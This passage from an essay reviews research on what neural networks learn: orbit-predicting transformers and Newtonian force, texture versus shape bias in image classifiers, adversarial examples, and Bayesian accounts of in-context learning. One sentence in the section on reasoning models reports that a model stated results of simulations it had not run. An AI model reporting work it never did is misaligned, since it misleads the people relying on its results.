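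In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the transformer's design to find out what had gone wrong, starting with the 7,000 bins. A transformer represents each bin by a list of numbers that starts out random, so neighbouring bins are at first no more related than distant ones. The network has to learn which bins are close together.

The network that Vafa and colleagues released had learned only a rough map of the bins' positions. The best weighted sum for recovering a bin's position had an R² of 0.86. A map this poor turns a circular orbit into four fuzzy clouds, and a network that can't work out distances accurately has little chance of finding a law that depends on 1/r². Using fewer bins improved the map far more than giving each bin a longer list of numbers. In a simpler experiment with waves, a network with twice as many bins needed more than twice as much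 data to learn an equally good map.

The alternative is to give the network the coordinates themselves. Vafa and colleagues tried that and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors build up. The network predicts a long orbit by treating its own predictions as new observations, so the errors grow until the planet falls into the star or flies away. They fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to handle slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks that used coordinates outperformed networks that used bins at every dataset size tested.

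Even these better networks didn't favour Newton's law when given 100 earlier positions. Linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9. When Liu and colleagues gave the network just the last two positions, the R² for force rose to about 0.999 and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

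Two positions are enough for a Newtonian calculation, because for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²,

and Newton's law gives the acceleration from the current position. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue it. This also averages out noise, and the networks with longer memories predicted orbits *better*. Someone who chose a design purely for its accuracy would therefore have ended up with the Keplerian network. Liu and colleagues tried a memory of two because they already knew that Newton's laws have this form.

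The calculation also works only because every star in the simulation had the same mass. If star masses varied, as they did in the original experiment, the network couldn't work out how strongly the star pulls from two positions and would need at least one more. The simulation also left out the planet's mass, so the "force" in these results is really an acceleration. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a transformer with a short memory would discover mass.

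### Containing a quantity and using it

The evidence that these networks represent ellipses or forces comes from linear probes, but a linear probe can find a quantity that the network doesn't use. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a network to predict a pendulum's motion, and a linear probe recovered the pendulum's energy perfectly. But when they replaced the energy value inside the network with one from a different swing, the change in the prediction had essentially no correlation with the change in energy (−0.01).

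They then trained a new output on the same internal features to predict how far the pendulum would swing, which depends on its energy. Overwriting the energy now changed the answer as expected, with a correlation of 0.97. The result for a planet's energy was similar but weaker. The correlation was −0.02 for the next position and 0.39 for an output that depends on energy. Their method may underestimate how much a network uses a quantity, because it alters only one copy and the network may hold several.

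Force is more closely tied to the next position than energy is, so a network might still use it. But this link also makes force easy for a linear probe to find. By the formula above, the acceleration is roughly proportional to the next position minus twice the current one plus the previous one. A layer that holds all three positions therefore contains the acceleration as a weighted sum, however the network arrived at its prediction. To show that a network calculates forces, someone would have to alter its internal representation of the force and check that the predicted path changes accordingly.

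### One setup or transformers in general

The original failure was partly due to the setup. A transformer can represent something close to Newtonian force when it uses coordinates instead of bins, is trained with noise and has a very short memory. Vafa and colleagues don't claim that networks can never find the law of gravitation, and they cite a 2023 study by Pablo Lemos and others that recovered it using a different type of network with Newton's laws of motion built in.

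Their broader conclusion, that accurate prediction doesn't by itself lead to Newton's law, has held up better. Liu and colleagues' most accurate networks were Keplerian. *JEPA-Anything* (2026), which uses a different design and training objective, also reports a Keplerian result. In one run, the network's internal frequencies scaled with orbit size to the power −1.4991, almost exactly the −1.5 in Kepler's third law. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) reports more generally that current training objectives for these models fail to recover the process that generated the data.

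In the blog post *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu suggests that the training task is too narrow. If a network only has to predict simple orbits, many internal models will do equally well. Continuing an ellipse works for simple orbits but not for chaotic systems. Newton's laws apply to both, so more varied training might favour them. This is plausible, but none of the orbit experiments tests it.

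Language models have an advantage here because they can learn physics from text. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave three of them a planet's positions and ten values of the force, without saying that the values were forces, and asked for the remaining values. Most of the answers were poor. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) let Claude Opus 4.7 run 16 rounds of experiments in a simulated world before stating the law. Gravity there weakened in proportion to distance instead of distance squared, and the model stated the law correctly. That is a real scientific inference, but it doesn't show what a network would learn from orbits alone.

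### Mass, force and the choice of state

All these experiments test for quantities that the experimenters chose, which may not be the variables that generated the data. Vafa and colleagues' program picked the masses and the size and elongation of each orbit at random, then solved Kepler's equation to find the planet's position on the ellipse over time. Newton's law implies the same path, but the program didn't need to calculate a force. A network that represents the size and elongation of an ellipse has therefore recovered some of the quantities that produced its data.

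A network that calculated Newtonian forces would not necessarily favour fundamental properties either, because in Einstein's theory, which replaced Newton's, gravity is the curvature of spacetime and not a force.

The inductive bias probe also can't settle Goodman's riddle, at least in its simplest form. If an emerald's state is its colour together with whether someone observes it before the set time, switching to grue and bleen only renames the states, so each network gets the same score under either description. Vafa and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one when testing whether a network tracks an Othello board. But Bradley and his critics disagree about which of these descriptions a reasoner should use to extend a pattern.

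The orbit version does depend on the description, because the made-up answers are weighted sums of masses, positions and velocities. Given the masses, the shape and orientation of the ellipse and the planet's place on it contain the same information as the planet's position and velocity. A network that generalised smoothly in terms of the ellipse could still get a low score.

A more direct test would use cases where continuing an ellipse and applying Newton's law give different predictions, such as when a passing star pulls a planet out of its orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that only a network that had learned the underlying law would predict accurately in situations very different from its training data, but they didn't test this.

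## Image classifiers: shape, texture and patterns people cannot see

An experimenter can tell which of two features a network follows only when the two point to different answers. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, created images with this conflict by giving one object the surface of another. Their best-known picture shows a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People see a cat, but ResNet-50, a widely used network, assigned a probability of 64% to "Indian elephant" and almost all the rest to a kind of lemur and a black swan.

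### Cats with elephant skin

ResNet-50 and the three other networks in the main comparison were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters to every part of an image. They were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Geirhos and colleagues chose 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures, such as fur or rows of bottles, that all four networks classified correctly. A program combined them into 1,280 images, each with the shape of one category and the texture of another. People saw an image for 0.3 seconds, then clicked on one of 16 icons to say what it showed.

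Geirhos and colleagues counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. People's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16.

Training on different images changed this preference. The researchers repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet have less need to learn shapes, because small patches often contain enough information to narrow down the category. A network that could only use patches 9 pixels wide had the right category among its top five answers for 70% of ordinary images, but for only 10% of repainted ones.

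### Suppressing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute what the conflict test measures. The texture often covered the background as well as the object, so the networks received more texture than shape. Some textures also contained parts of shapes, such as the contours of a chair. People clicked on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

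Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. They cut each image into 9 squares and shuffled them to disrupt the object's overall shape. Cutting it into 36 squares also broke up local shapes, such as an ear or a wheel. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but keeps edges, and removed colour by converting the images to greyscale. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

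| Cue suppressed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 97 | 83 | 94 | 96 |
| Local shape | 76 | 28 | 62 | 76 |
| Texture | 98 | 80 | 87 | 95 |
| Colour | 100 | 92 | 95 | 98 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy when each image was cut into 36 squares and the squares were shuffled. A network that relied mainly on texture should have lost little, because each square keeps its texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that networks like ResNet-50 depend on local shape. CLIP, which learned from images paired with captions, came closest to people.

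The comparison between shape and texture isn't quite fair, though, because by the researchers' own measures, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates false edges where the squares meet. The small loss from smoothing may therefore understate how much the networks use texture. The two studies also agree more than their titles suggest. In both, older networks depend on small-scale detail much more than people do, and training changes how much networks depend on it.

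Researchers still disagree about how to measure whether networks rely on shape or texture. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that networks free to choose from all their categories identified the shape in only 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. The ratio of shape answers to texture answers doesn't show this low accuracy, because a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same ratio as one that gets 80% and 20%. Kim and colleagues also think that Burgert and colleagues don't fully account for low-level texture. Kim and colleagues' test shows shapes and textures separately, using objects that people recognise by one or the other, such as clocks and strawberries. Networks trained on ImageNet recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures on average, but since the two sets contain different objects,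 these figures don't show which cue a network would follow if both were present.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks still mostly follow texture on a new set of images whose shape and texture conflict, and that training with language shifts them towards shape. But researchers now interpret such results more cautiously. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports a similar shift towards shape, describes it as a change of preference, and notes that the test doesn't show how strictly a network relies on texture.

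Shape and texture are both surface features. An animal is a cat more because of its ancestry and biology than because of its outline, so a preference for shape wouldn't be a preference for fundamental properties either. The most useful surface feature depends on the subject. Burgert and colleagues found that removing texture did much more damage to networks trained on satellite photographs, where fields and housing estates have distinctive textures, than to networks trained on everyday photographs. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

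### Why a less reliable feature can win

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the right answer in the training data, from its *availability*, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input. A *shortcut* is a feature that is more available but less predictive than the one the developer wants the network to use.

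In the earlier example, a network learns to tell emeralds from glass, and most of the emeralds lie on black velvet. Suppose the flaws inside a stone identify it correctly 90% of the time, and the background does so 85% of the time. Hermann and colleagues represent each feature as a number that averages +μ for one class and −μ for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. Guessing the class from the number's sign is right 90% of the time if μ is 1.28, and 85% if μ is 1.04.

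Now multiply the background number by an amplification factor a, as might happen if the velvet fills more of the picture than the stone does. This makes the background no more reliable, because it stretches the gap between the classes and the variation within them by the same proportion. But by Hermann and colleagues' analysis, a simple nonlinear network will be more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of a and μ. If the flaws have an amplification of 1, the background wins whenever

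a × 1.04 > 1.28,

which means whenever a is above about 1.24. With an amplification of 1.5, the background scores 1.55 against 1.28 for the flaws, although it is wrong half as often again.

An ideal statistician would ignore the amplification. If the two numbers are correlated as strongly as in Hermann and colleagues' experiments (0.6 within each class), the most accurate rule gives the flaws about 2.5 times as much weight as the background, once both are on the same scale. The amplification affects the network for the same reason that a change of inputs affected the perceptron.

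The threshold of 1.24 comes from an approximation for very wide networks with one hidden layer, so it won't be exact for real networks. But experiments support the general point. Hermann and colleagues found that deeper networks were more biased towards the available feature, while networks with only linear units were almost unbiased. They also trained a ResNet-18 on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the answer. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied too much on the circle's colour, even when the square's colour was more reliable.

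Photographs gave similar results. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds shown against backgrounds of land or water. The bird itself indicated the right answer 99% of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds with mismatched backgrounds fell much further than it would have for an ideal classifier. Accuracy rose again when they shrank the background or removed its colour.

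Availability may also explain part of the preference for texture. Hermann and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which networks chose shape more often as the experimenters faded out the background texture. That supports Burgert and colleagues' complaint that the original images contained too much texture. Outside artificial data, however, a feature's availability is harder to separate from its correlation with the right answer. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that, by its measure, a shortcut's availability rises with the strength of that correlation.

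### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Some of the features that networks use are invisible to people. An *adversarial example* is an image altered very slightly to make a network misclassify it. In a famous case, an imperceptible change to a photograph of a panda made a network classify it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Many researchers thought such errors occurred because networks fit random noise in their training images.

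Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested another explanation, that the alterations change patterns which really do help to predict what an image shows. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a network on ordinary photographs.
2. They altered each training photograph imperceptibly until this network assigned it to a different, randomly chosen category. A dog might now count as a cat.
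3. They labelled the altered photograph with the new category, so that to a person it was a picture of a dog with the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly on CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and 87.9% on a simplified version of ImageNet, compared with 95.3% and 96.6% for networks trained in the normal way. If the alterations were meaningless, it should have done no better than chance.

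In a second version, the new label depended on the old one, so every dog might be relabelled a cat and every cat a bird. The visible features then predicted the training labels too, but a network that followed them would call ordinary dogs cats. Testing on ordinary images therefore put the visible features in conflict with the imperceptible ones. The networks still classified 43.7% and 64.4% of ordinary images correctly, so they must have learned much from the imperceptible patterns, even though the visible features predicted the training labels just as well.

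A pattern can be predictive and still be too faint to see. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels, and the average brightness of each is 0.02 standard deviations above a midpoint in pictures of cats and 0.02 below it in pictures of dogs. If the pixels vary independently, their total is on average 2 standard deviations from its midpoint, which is enough to identify the animal about 98% of the time. Darkening every pixel in a picture of a cat by 0.04 standard deviations would be almost impossible to notice, yet it would make the total indicate "dog" just as reliably. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) describes patterns of this general kind, which combine many weak cues.

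Visible features could explain part of the original result. In *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh shows that faint traces of them in the altered images could account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points in the first version. They can't easily explain the second version, in which visible features lead to wrong answers. Only some adversarial examples use predictive patterns. In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (2019), Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't fool other networks and from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) also separates examples that exploit predictive patterns from those that merely hit a blind spot in one network.

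The experiment also works on medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained only on the imperceptible patterns in one set of tissue images scored 59%, where guessing would score 11%. On the same images, an ordinary network scored 89%, and one trained to resist small alterations, and so to ignore such patterns, scored 76%. The patterns helped only while the test images resembled the training images. When the researchers blurred the test images or added noise and other distortions, the ordinary network dropped to 25% and the resistant one to 46%.

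### Buckner's deeper riddle

Hermann and colleagues' results show that networks rely on some features more than on others that are equally predictive. Ilyas and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they say that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature. But the features that networks rely on more needn't be the ones that people notice.

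In *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the philosopher Cameron Buckner connects this to Goodman's riddle about green and grue. He begins with a well-known response to Goodman from W. V. Quine, who wrote in *Natural Kinds* (1969) that people have "an innate flair" for natural kinds. As Buckner presents the argument, evolution gave us this sense of similarity. Green things strike us as alike because noticing green things helped our ancestors survive. We therefore have some reason to trust our inclination to project green.

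This explains our habits better than it justifies them. Green and grue would have predicted equally well in the past, so natural selection could not have favoured green for its accuracy. Selection could have favoured green because it was easier to detect with the eyes our ancestors already had, but then green would be a convenient feature for people, much as velvet is for a network.

Quine didn't think our sense of similarity picked out what is fundamental. *Simple Colours* (2009) quotes his remark that colour, though dominant among the qualities we notice, is "undistinguished in cosmic circles". He expected mature sciences to gradually replace the innate standards of similarity that evolution gave us with whatever their best theories required.

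Buckner asks whether a science could also start from patterns that evolution never equipped us to see. If a network can extract predictive patterns of this kind, Quine's argument gives us no reason to prefer our own starting point, because the argument was always a practical one. Buckner's main example is AlphaFold, a program that predicts how a chain of amino acids folds into a protein. On its first entry in a prediction contest, it beat the best existing models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that such networks may use complex patterns spread along the whole chain, which people can't take in. If so, scientists who care only about prediction and control should perhaps adopt those patterns, even if nobody feels that they understand the result.

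### Artefacts and real properties

A pattern can predict something without being part of it. Buckner calls such a pattern an *artefact* and gives lens flare as an example. You can use the streaks in a photograph to work out where the sun was, but the lens produced them. He also describes a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight gave him visual migraines whenever he cycled through it. He had them nowhere else in Germany, so the shimmering shapes he saw were a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but they were not part of it.

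However, a pattern that people cannot see is not necessarily an artefact. Many birds have a type of colour-detecting cell that we lack, so plumage that looks dull to us may have bright contrasts for them. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests a more ordinary possibility, that many of the patterns in adversarial examples are small pieces of features we do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

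Buckner proposes to find out where such patterns come from. For example, image-generating networks used to produce images with faint checkerboards, until researchers traced the checkerboards to one step in the calculation and changed that step. He also recommends *triangulation*, which means analysing the same data with very different methods. A pattern that appears under every method is less likely to be a product of any one of them.

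In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) made one set of small photographs that contained only the imperceptible patterns and another that contained only the visible features. They trained networks on each set in the ordinary way, with labels, and by three methods that use no labels. With labels, the imperceptible patterns alone gave 65% of the accuracy that the original images gave. With a diffusion model, which learns by removing noise from images, they gave only 14%. The visible features gave 88% with labels and 86% with the diffusion model. Li and colleagues conclude that the imperceptible patterns are shortcuts specific to one method of training.

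That is good evidence that the patterns are less widely useful than visible features, but weaker evidence that they are artefacts. If most of the observers were human, the same test would suggest that a bird's plumage lacks the colours humans cannot see. The result also depends on what the experimenter varies. Ilyas and colleagues varied the network's design but kept the training method, and found that different designs learned many of the same patterns.

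Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for imperceptible patterns that mislead networks on unaltered photographs. Out of 50,000 ImageNet images, they found 2,140 that a standard ResNet-50 got wrong and a version trained to resist small alterations got right. Filtering out fine detail corrected 32% of these errors, though almost any change will correct some errors in a set that contains only errors. In a stronger test, they transplanted the fine detail from these images into other photographs, and the wrong answer carried over only 0.17% of the time. Different network designs also had trouble with mostly different images. These misleading patterns therefore seem to depend on a particular combination of network and image, as we would expect of artefacts. However, only the standard network was right on another 5,002 images, and any patterns that helped it there may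 be different from the ones that misled it.

Buckner's remaining test is intervention. A drug that stopped his migraines would have removed the shapes he saw without changing the trees, so the shapes were not part of the forest. To test an imperceptible pattern in photographs of cats, an experimenter could photograph the same cats with several cameras, then trim their fur and photograph them again. A pattern that changed with the camera but not with the fur would be an artefact of photography, while one that changed with the fur but not with the camera would belong to the cats. Distorting the images, as Mouton and colleagues did, can't distinguish these cases, because blurring can remove real features such as whiskers as easily as artefacts.

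Intervention has a clearer use in the study of proteins. If chemists could use one of the patterns Buckner describes to produce a chosen fold, he would count that as strong evidence that the pattern was real. Such a pattern might also depend on how charges are arranged along the chain. If it did, a feature that no person can recognise would be closer to Lewis's fundamental properties than green is.

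## Examples in a prompt: whether language models update like Bayesians

Image classifiers learn by changing their weights. A language model can also pick up a pattern from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it, while its weights stay fixed. An explainer from the Stanford AI Lab shows how the examples can determine whether a model labels news items by topic or as positive or negative. Researchers call this *in-context learning*, and many describe it as Bayesian inference.

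### Pretraining as a source of priors

On the Bayesian account, a model gets a prior over tasks from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. The examples in the prompt are then evidence about which task it faces.

Suppose a prompt labels some objects as "daxes", and the rule is either that green things are daxes or that round things are. In the pretraining data, objects are sorted by colour four times as often as by shape, so the colour rule starts with probability 0.8, and 5% of labels are wrong. The model has to predict whether a green square is a dax.

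| Latest example | Rules it fits | Probability of the colour rule | Chance that a green square is a dax |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.80 | 77% |
| Green circle: dax | both | 0.80 | 77% |
| Blue square: not a dax | both | 0.80 | 77% |
| Blue circle: dax | shape only | 0.17 | 21% |

The first two examples fit both rules and leave the prior unchanged, just as early green emeralds do for green and grue. The third is 19 times as probable under the shape rule as under the other (0.95 divided by 0.05), so it reverses the prediction.

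Xie and colleagues gave an influential version of this account in 2022. As *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) explains, they showed that, under certain assumptions, an ideal predictor trained on a mixture of simple random processes would learn from prompts in this way. Experiments with language models on artificial text supported the result. But the result doesn't cover ordinary prompts, and it doesn't imply that pretraining itself is conditionalisation.

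### When the Bayesian description makes a prediction

In one sense, every language model conditionalises. It gives a probability to each possible next symbol, and multiplying the probabilities of a text's successive symbols gives the probability of the whole text. These probabilities form a prior over texts, and the model's predictions after a prompt are exactly what conditionalising that prior on the prompt would produce. The same is true of a program that always gives a low probability to the symbol it has just seen, so calling a model Bayesian is informative only if we also say something about its prior, such as that it covers a short list of rules or ignores the order of the examples.

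With an addition like that, the description can predict things that a summary of past behaviour doesn't. The blue circle in the table shares neither colour nor shape with the green square, so a learner that labelled objects by their resemblance to earlier ones would ignore it, but a Bayesian choosing between the two rules would change her mind. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021), by Ishita Dasgupta (not Shamik Dasgupta) and colleagues, builds a test on this contrast, in which the extra example counts against the shape rule. People typically then go by colour, while a learner that relies on resemblance stays undecided.

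### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested models on data whose order carries no information, such as coin tosses. A Bayesian with an exchangeable prior must then satisfy the *martingale property*. Given what she has seen so far, her probability for the next observation equals her probability for any later one:

P(next stone is green | data) = P(k-th stone from now is green | data).

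After seeing one green stone, the reasoner who puts equal weight on colour frequencies gives the second a 2/3 chance of being green. If it is green, her probability that the third is green will rise to 3/4, and if it is blue, it will fall to 1/2. Her present probability for the third is therefore 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Imagining the second stone correctly leaves her prediction for the third unchanged.

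Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the results of 50 tosses of a biased coin and had them generate more. Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4 often didn't. Over 100 tosses, more of them fell outside it. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, even over a short continuation. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

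Long continuations are a harsh test, as the researchers acknowledge. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of going wrong within 25 steps and a 63% chance within 100. Failure is also evidence only against the model being a Bayesian who ignores the order of the tosses. A Bayesian who suspects that the tosses follow a pattern can coherently give different probabilities to the next toss and the one after it.

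A model could also pass the test even if the order of the examples affected its predictions. Suppose a forecaster, like the network with a single weight, moves halfway towards each new observation, which is 1 for a green stone and 0 for a blue one. If she starts at 60%, she has a 60% chance of moving to 80% and a 40% chance of moving to 30%, which averages 60%. She therefore passes, even though the order of the stones affects her final forecast.

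Real models may resemble this forecaster. Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, found that models update in a roughly Bayesian way but give less weight to older evidence. If each observation has 0.9 times the weight of the next, an observation ten steps back has about a third of the weight of the latest, and the total weight of the evidence never exceeds that of ten new observations. Discounting older evidence is sensible when the underlying probabilities shift over time, as they did in these experiments, but it wastes evidence when they are fixed.

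Models can also learn when order matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to predict people's answers in psychology experiments. Shuffling the earlier trials hardly changed the models' predictions in a task with independent trials, but did change them in a task where each question depended on the previous answer. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that order effects rule out an exact match with Bayesian prediction, and proposes measuring how much they reduce accuracy. That seems more useful than asking whether the match is exact, since nobody expects a trained network to match any formula exactly.

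### Remembered urns and new ones

If a model behaves as though it had a prior over tasks, that prior might cover only the tasks it was trained on or extend to new ones. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied these two possibilities in small transformers in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. In one of their three settings, the transformers had to predict the next ball in a sequence drawn from an urn, and each urn had its own random mix of ball types.

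A *memorising* predictor assumes that the current urn is one of the training urns and works out which. A *generalising* predictor assumes that the urn could have any mix of colours. With two colours, the generaliser is the reasoner who puts equal weight on every possible colour frequency.

Suppose the two training urns are 90% green and 20% green, and a new urn yields five green balls and five blue ones. The memoriser assigns a 95% probability to this being the 20% urn and gives the next ball a 24% chance of being green, while the generaliser gives it a 50% chance. However, the memoriser predicts better on the training urns.

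Networks trained on few urns behaved like the memoriser, and networks trained on many behaved like the generaliser. With numbers in between, a network generalised at first and then shifted towards memorising as training continued. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this with a formula for the odds of the two strategies:

log(odds of memorising) = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK.

Here N is the amount of training, ΔL is the memoriser's advantage in predicting the training sequences, and ΔK is a penalty for its greater complexity, since it has to store every urn. The constants γ and α describe how fast evidence accumulates. As in singular learning theory, the penalty outweighs the better fit early in training, and the better fit outweighs the penalty later.

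After fitting three numbers in each setting, Wurgaft and colleagues closely predicted the transformers' outputs throughout training, with a rank correlation averaging 0.97 for the urns. The formula also implies that the time until a network switches to memorising grows faster than the penalty. If α were 1/2, for example, doubling the penalty would quadruple the time, other things being equal. The observed switching times grew faster than the number of urns, roughly as predicted. A list of which networks memorised and which generalised would have given no reason to expect this. But the formula covers only sequences from the training urns, in settings where two strategies account for nearly everything the network does.

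The generaliser's prior matches the process that produced the urns, so these networks did learn something about how their data arose. They used this prior while it was the simpler way to predict, but many switched to memorising once that worked better.

### Models that reason before they answer

Falck and colleagues tested models that answered immediately. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared more recent models with and without a reasoning stage, in which a model writes out intermediate steps. The models had to identify a protein from eight invented classes, using up to six experiments. The prompt gave the prior and all the probabilities needed to apply Bayes' rule.

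Without reasoning, every model's final probability for the right class was at least 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, the models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B did as well as the ideal Bayesian. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly but reported results of simulations it hadn't run. Once it could run code, it did as well as the ideal Bayesian.

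These abilities are real, but they are weak evidence about a model's own prior, because the prompt supplied one. A student who can apply Bayes' rule in an exam may still form everyday expectations in some other way.

Another of their tests bears more directly on whether a model has a single prior. They asked for probabilities of related events and checked whether a bookmaker could exploit the answers. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers were usually exploitable. When they asked the questions in one conversation, the answers were exploitable in three of 30 cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in only one for Gemma 4. A model may therefore give coherent probabilities within a conversation without keeping the same ones across conversations.

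Training can also make models more Bayesian when they answer immediately. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied models that recommend flights after seeing which ones a user chose earlier. One model had learned from the user's true choices, and another from an ideal Bayesian's guesses, including the wrong ones. The model that learned from the guesses agreed with the ideal Bayesian 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the other model; chance would give 33%. When the model that learned from the guesses disagreed, it usually leaned towards the Bayesian's second choice rather than its last.

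Using linear probes, Tsvilodub and colleagues recovered the Bayesian's probabilities for the user's preferences more accurately from the model trained to imitate the Bayesian than from the model trained on true choices. Because a network can contain a quantity without using it, they also copied the imitating model's internal representations into the other model. This improved the other model's agreement with the Bayesian, though not to the imitating model's level. These results are better evidence of something like Bayesian belief than matching answers could be, but only for a task on which researchers had trained the model to imitate a Bayesian.

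### Feeding a model its own guesses

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried to measure GPT-4's priors. They told it a man's age and asked how long he would live. They picked a random age between 1 and the predicted lifespan, told GPT-4 that this was another man's age, and asked again. They ran 100 such chains of 12 rounds each and treated the final answers as samples from GPT-4's prior over lifespans.

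If a reasoner samples each guess from her posterior, and the experimenter uses that guess to generate new data as she would expect, her guesses eventually follow her prior, whatever the starting point. This result depends on the sampling. Suppose she gives hypothesis A a prior of 0.8 and B a prior of 0.2, and each produces its own typical result 90% of the time. If she samples her guesses, 80% of them will be A in the long run. If she always names the more probable hypothesis, she will name whichever one the latest result is typical of, so she will guess A only half the time in the long run.

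This matters for one of Zhu and Griffiths's results. They showed GPT-4 ten coin tosses, asked how often the coin would land heads, and used the answer to generate ten more. The answers drifted towards 0% and 100%, as people's do, and they took this to reflect a prior favouring extreme proportions. But a model that repeated the observed proportion would drift too. If p is that proportion, p(1 − p) would shrink by a tenth per round on average, to 28% of its starting value after 12 rounds. Once a round produced ten heads, every later round would too. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) revisits this task and distinguishes models that sample their answers from those that answer deterministically.

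A better check is to use an elicited prior to predict the model's other answers. Zhu and Griffiths elicited a prior from GPT-4 about how strongly proteins switch genes on or off, then used it to predict GPT-4's judgements about new data. For proteins that switch genes on, the predictions correlated with GPT-4's judgements at 0.86 using the elicited prior and 0.85 using a flat prior. For proteins that switch genes off, the correlations were 0.79 with the elicited prior and 0.72 with the flat prior, but the flat prior had the smaller average error. The elicited prior therefore added little in this case.

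### Training a chosen prior into a network

Researchers can also choose a prior and train a network to behave as if it had that prior. In *Distilling Symbolic Priors for Concept Learning into Neural Networks*, Marinescu, McCoy and Griffiths (2024) started with a prior that assigns higher probability to shorter logical rules about objects with yes-or-no features. They drew 10,000 rules from this prior and trained a network on examples of each, to find starting weights from which it could learn a new rule in a few steps of gradient descent. Unlike in-context learning, this method changes the weights for each new task.

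In one comparison, the network received nine labelled objects and then classified all 16 possible ones. Its answers matched people's with an R² of 0.95. A network without the special training gave every object the same answer.

The method failed on a rarer rule, under which an object belongs to category A if its third and fourth features match. This is the rule for grue if one feature is being green and the other is being observed before the set time. The network classified all eight training examples correctly but leaned towards the wrong category on each of the eight new objects, while people leaned towards the right one every time. The network may have relied on the first two features, each of which alone is enough to classify six of the eight training examples correctly.

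Marinescu and colleagues suggest that the network did badly because rules with low prior probability had seldom appeared in its training, so it had learned the prior well only where the prior was high. A Bayesian with the same prior would also doubt such a rule at first, but would accept it once the evidence excluded simpler ones.

*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) reports a related failure. A network trained on many rules for producing strings of two to eight words couldn't learn simple rules that produced strings of other lengths. When researchers left rules for four-word strings out of the training, the network couldn't reliably handle those either, even though it had trained on both shorter and longer strings.

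### Testing language models on grue

The matching rule in that experiment had the same logical form as grue, but the examples ruled out the simpler alternatives. The experiment therefore didn't test Goodman's riddle, in which the evidence fits both a simpler rule and a grue-like one. Nobody seems to have published a direct test of which rule a language model would follow in that case.

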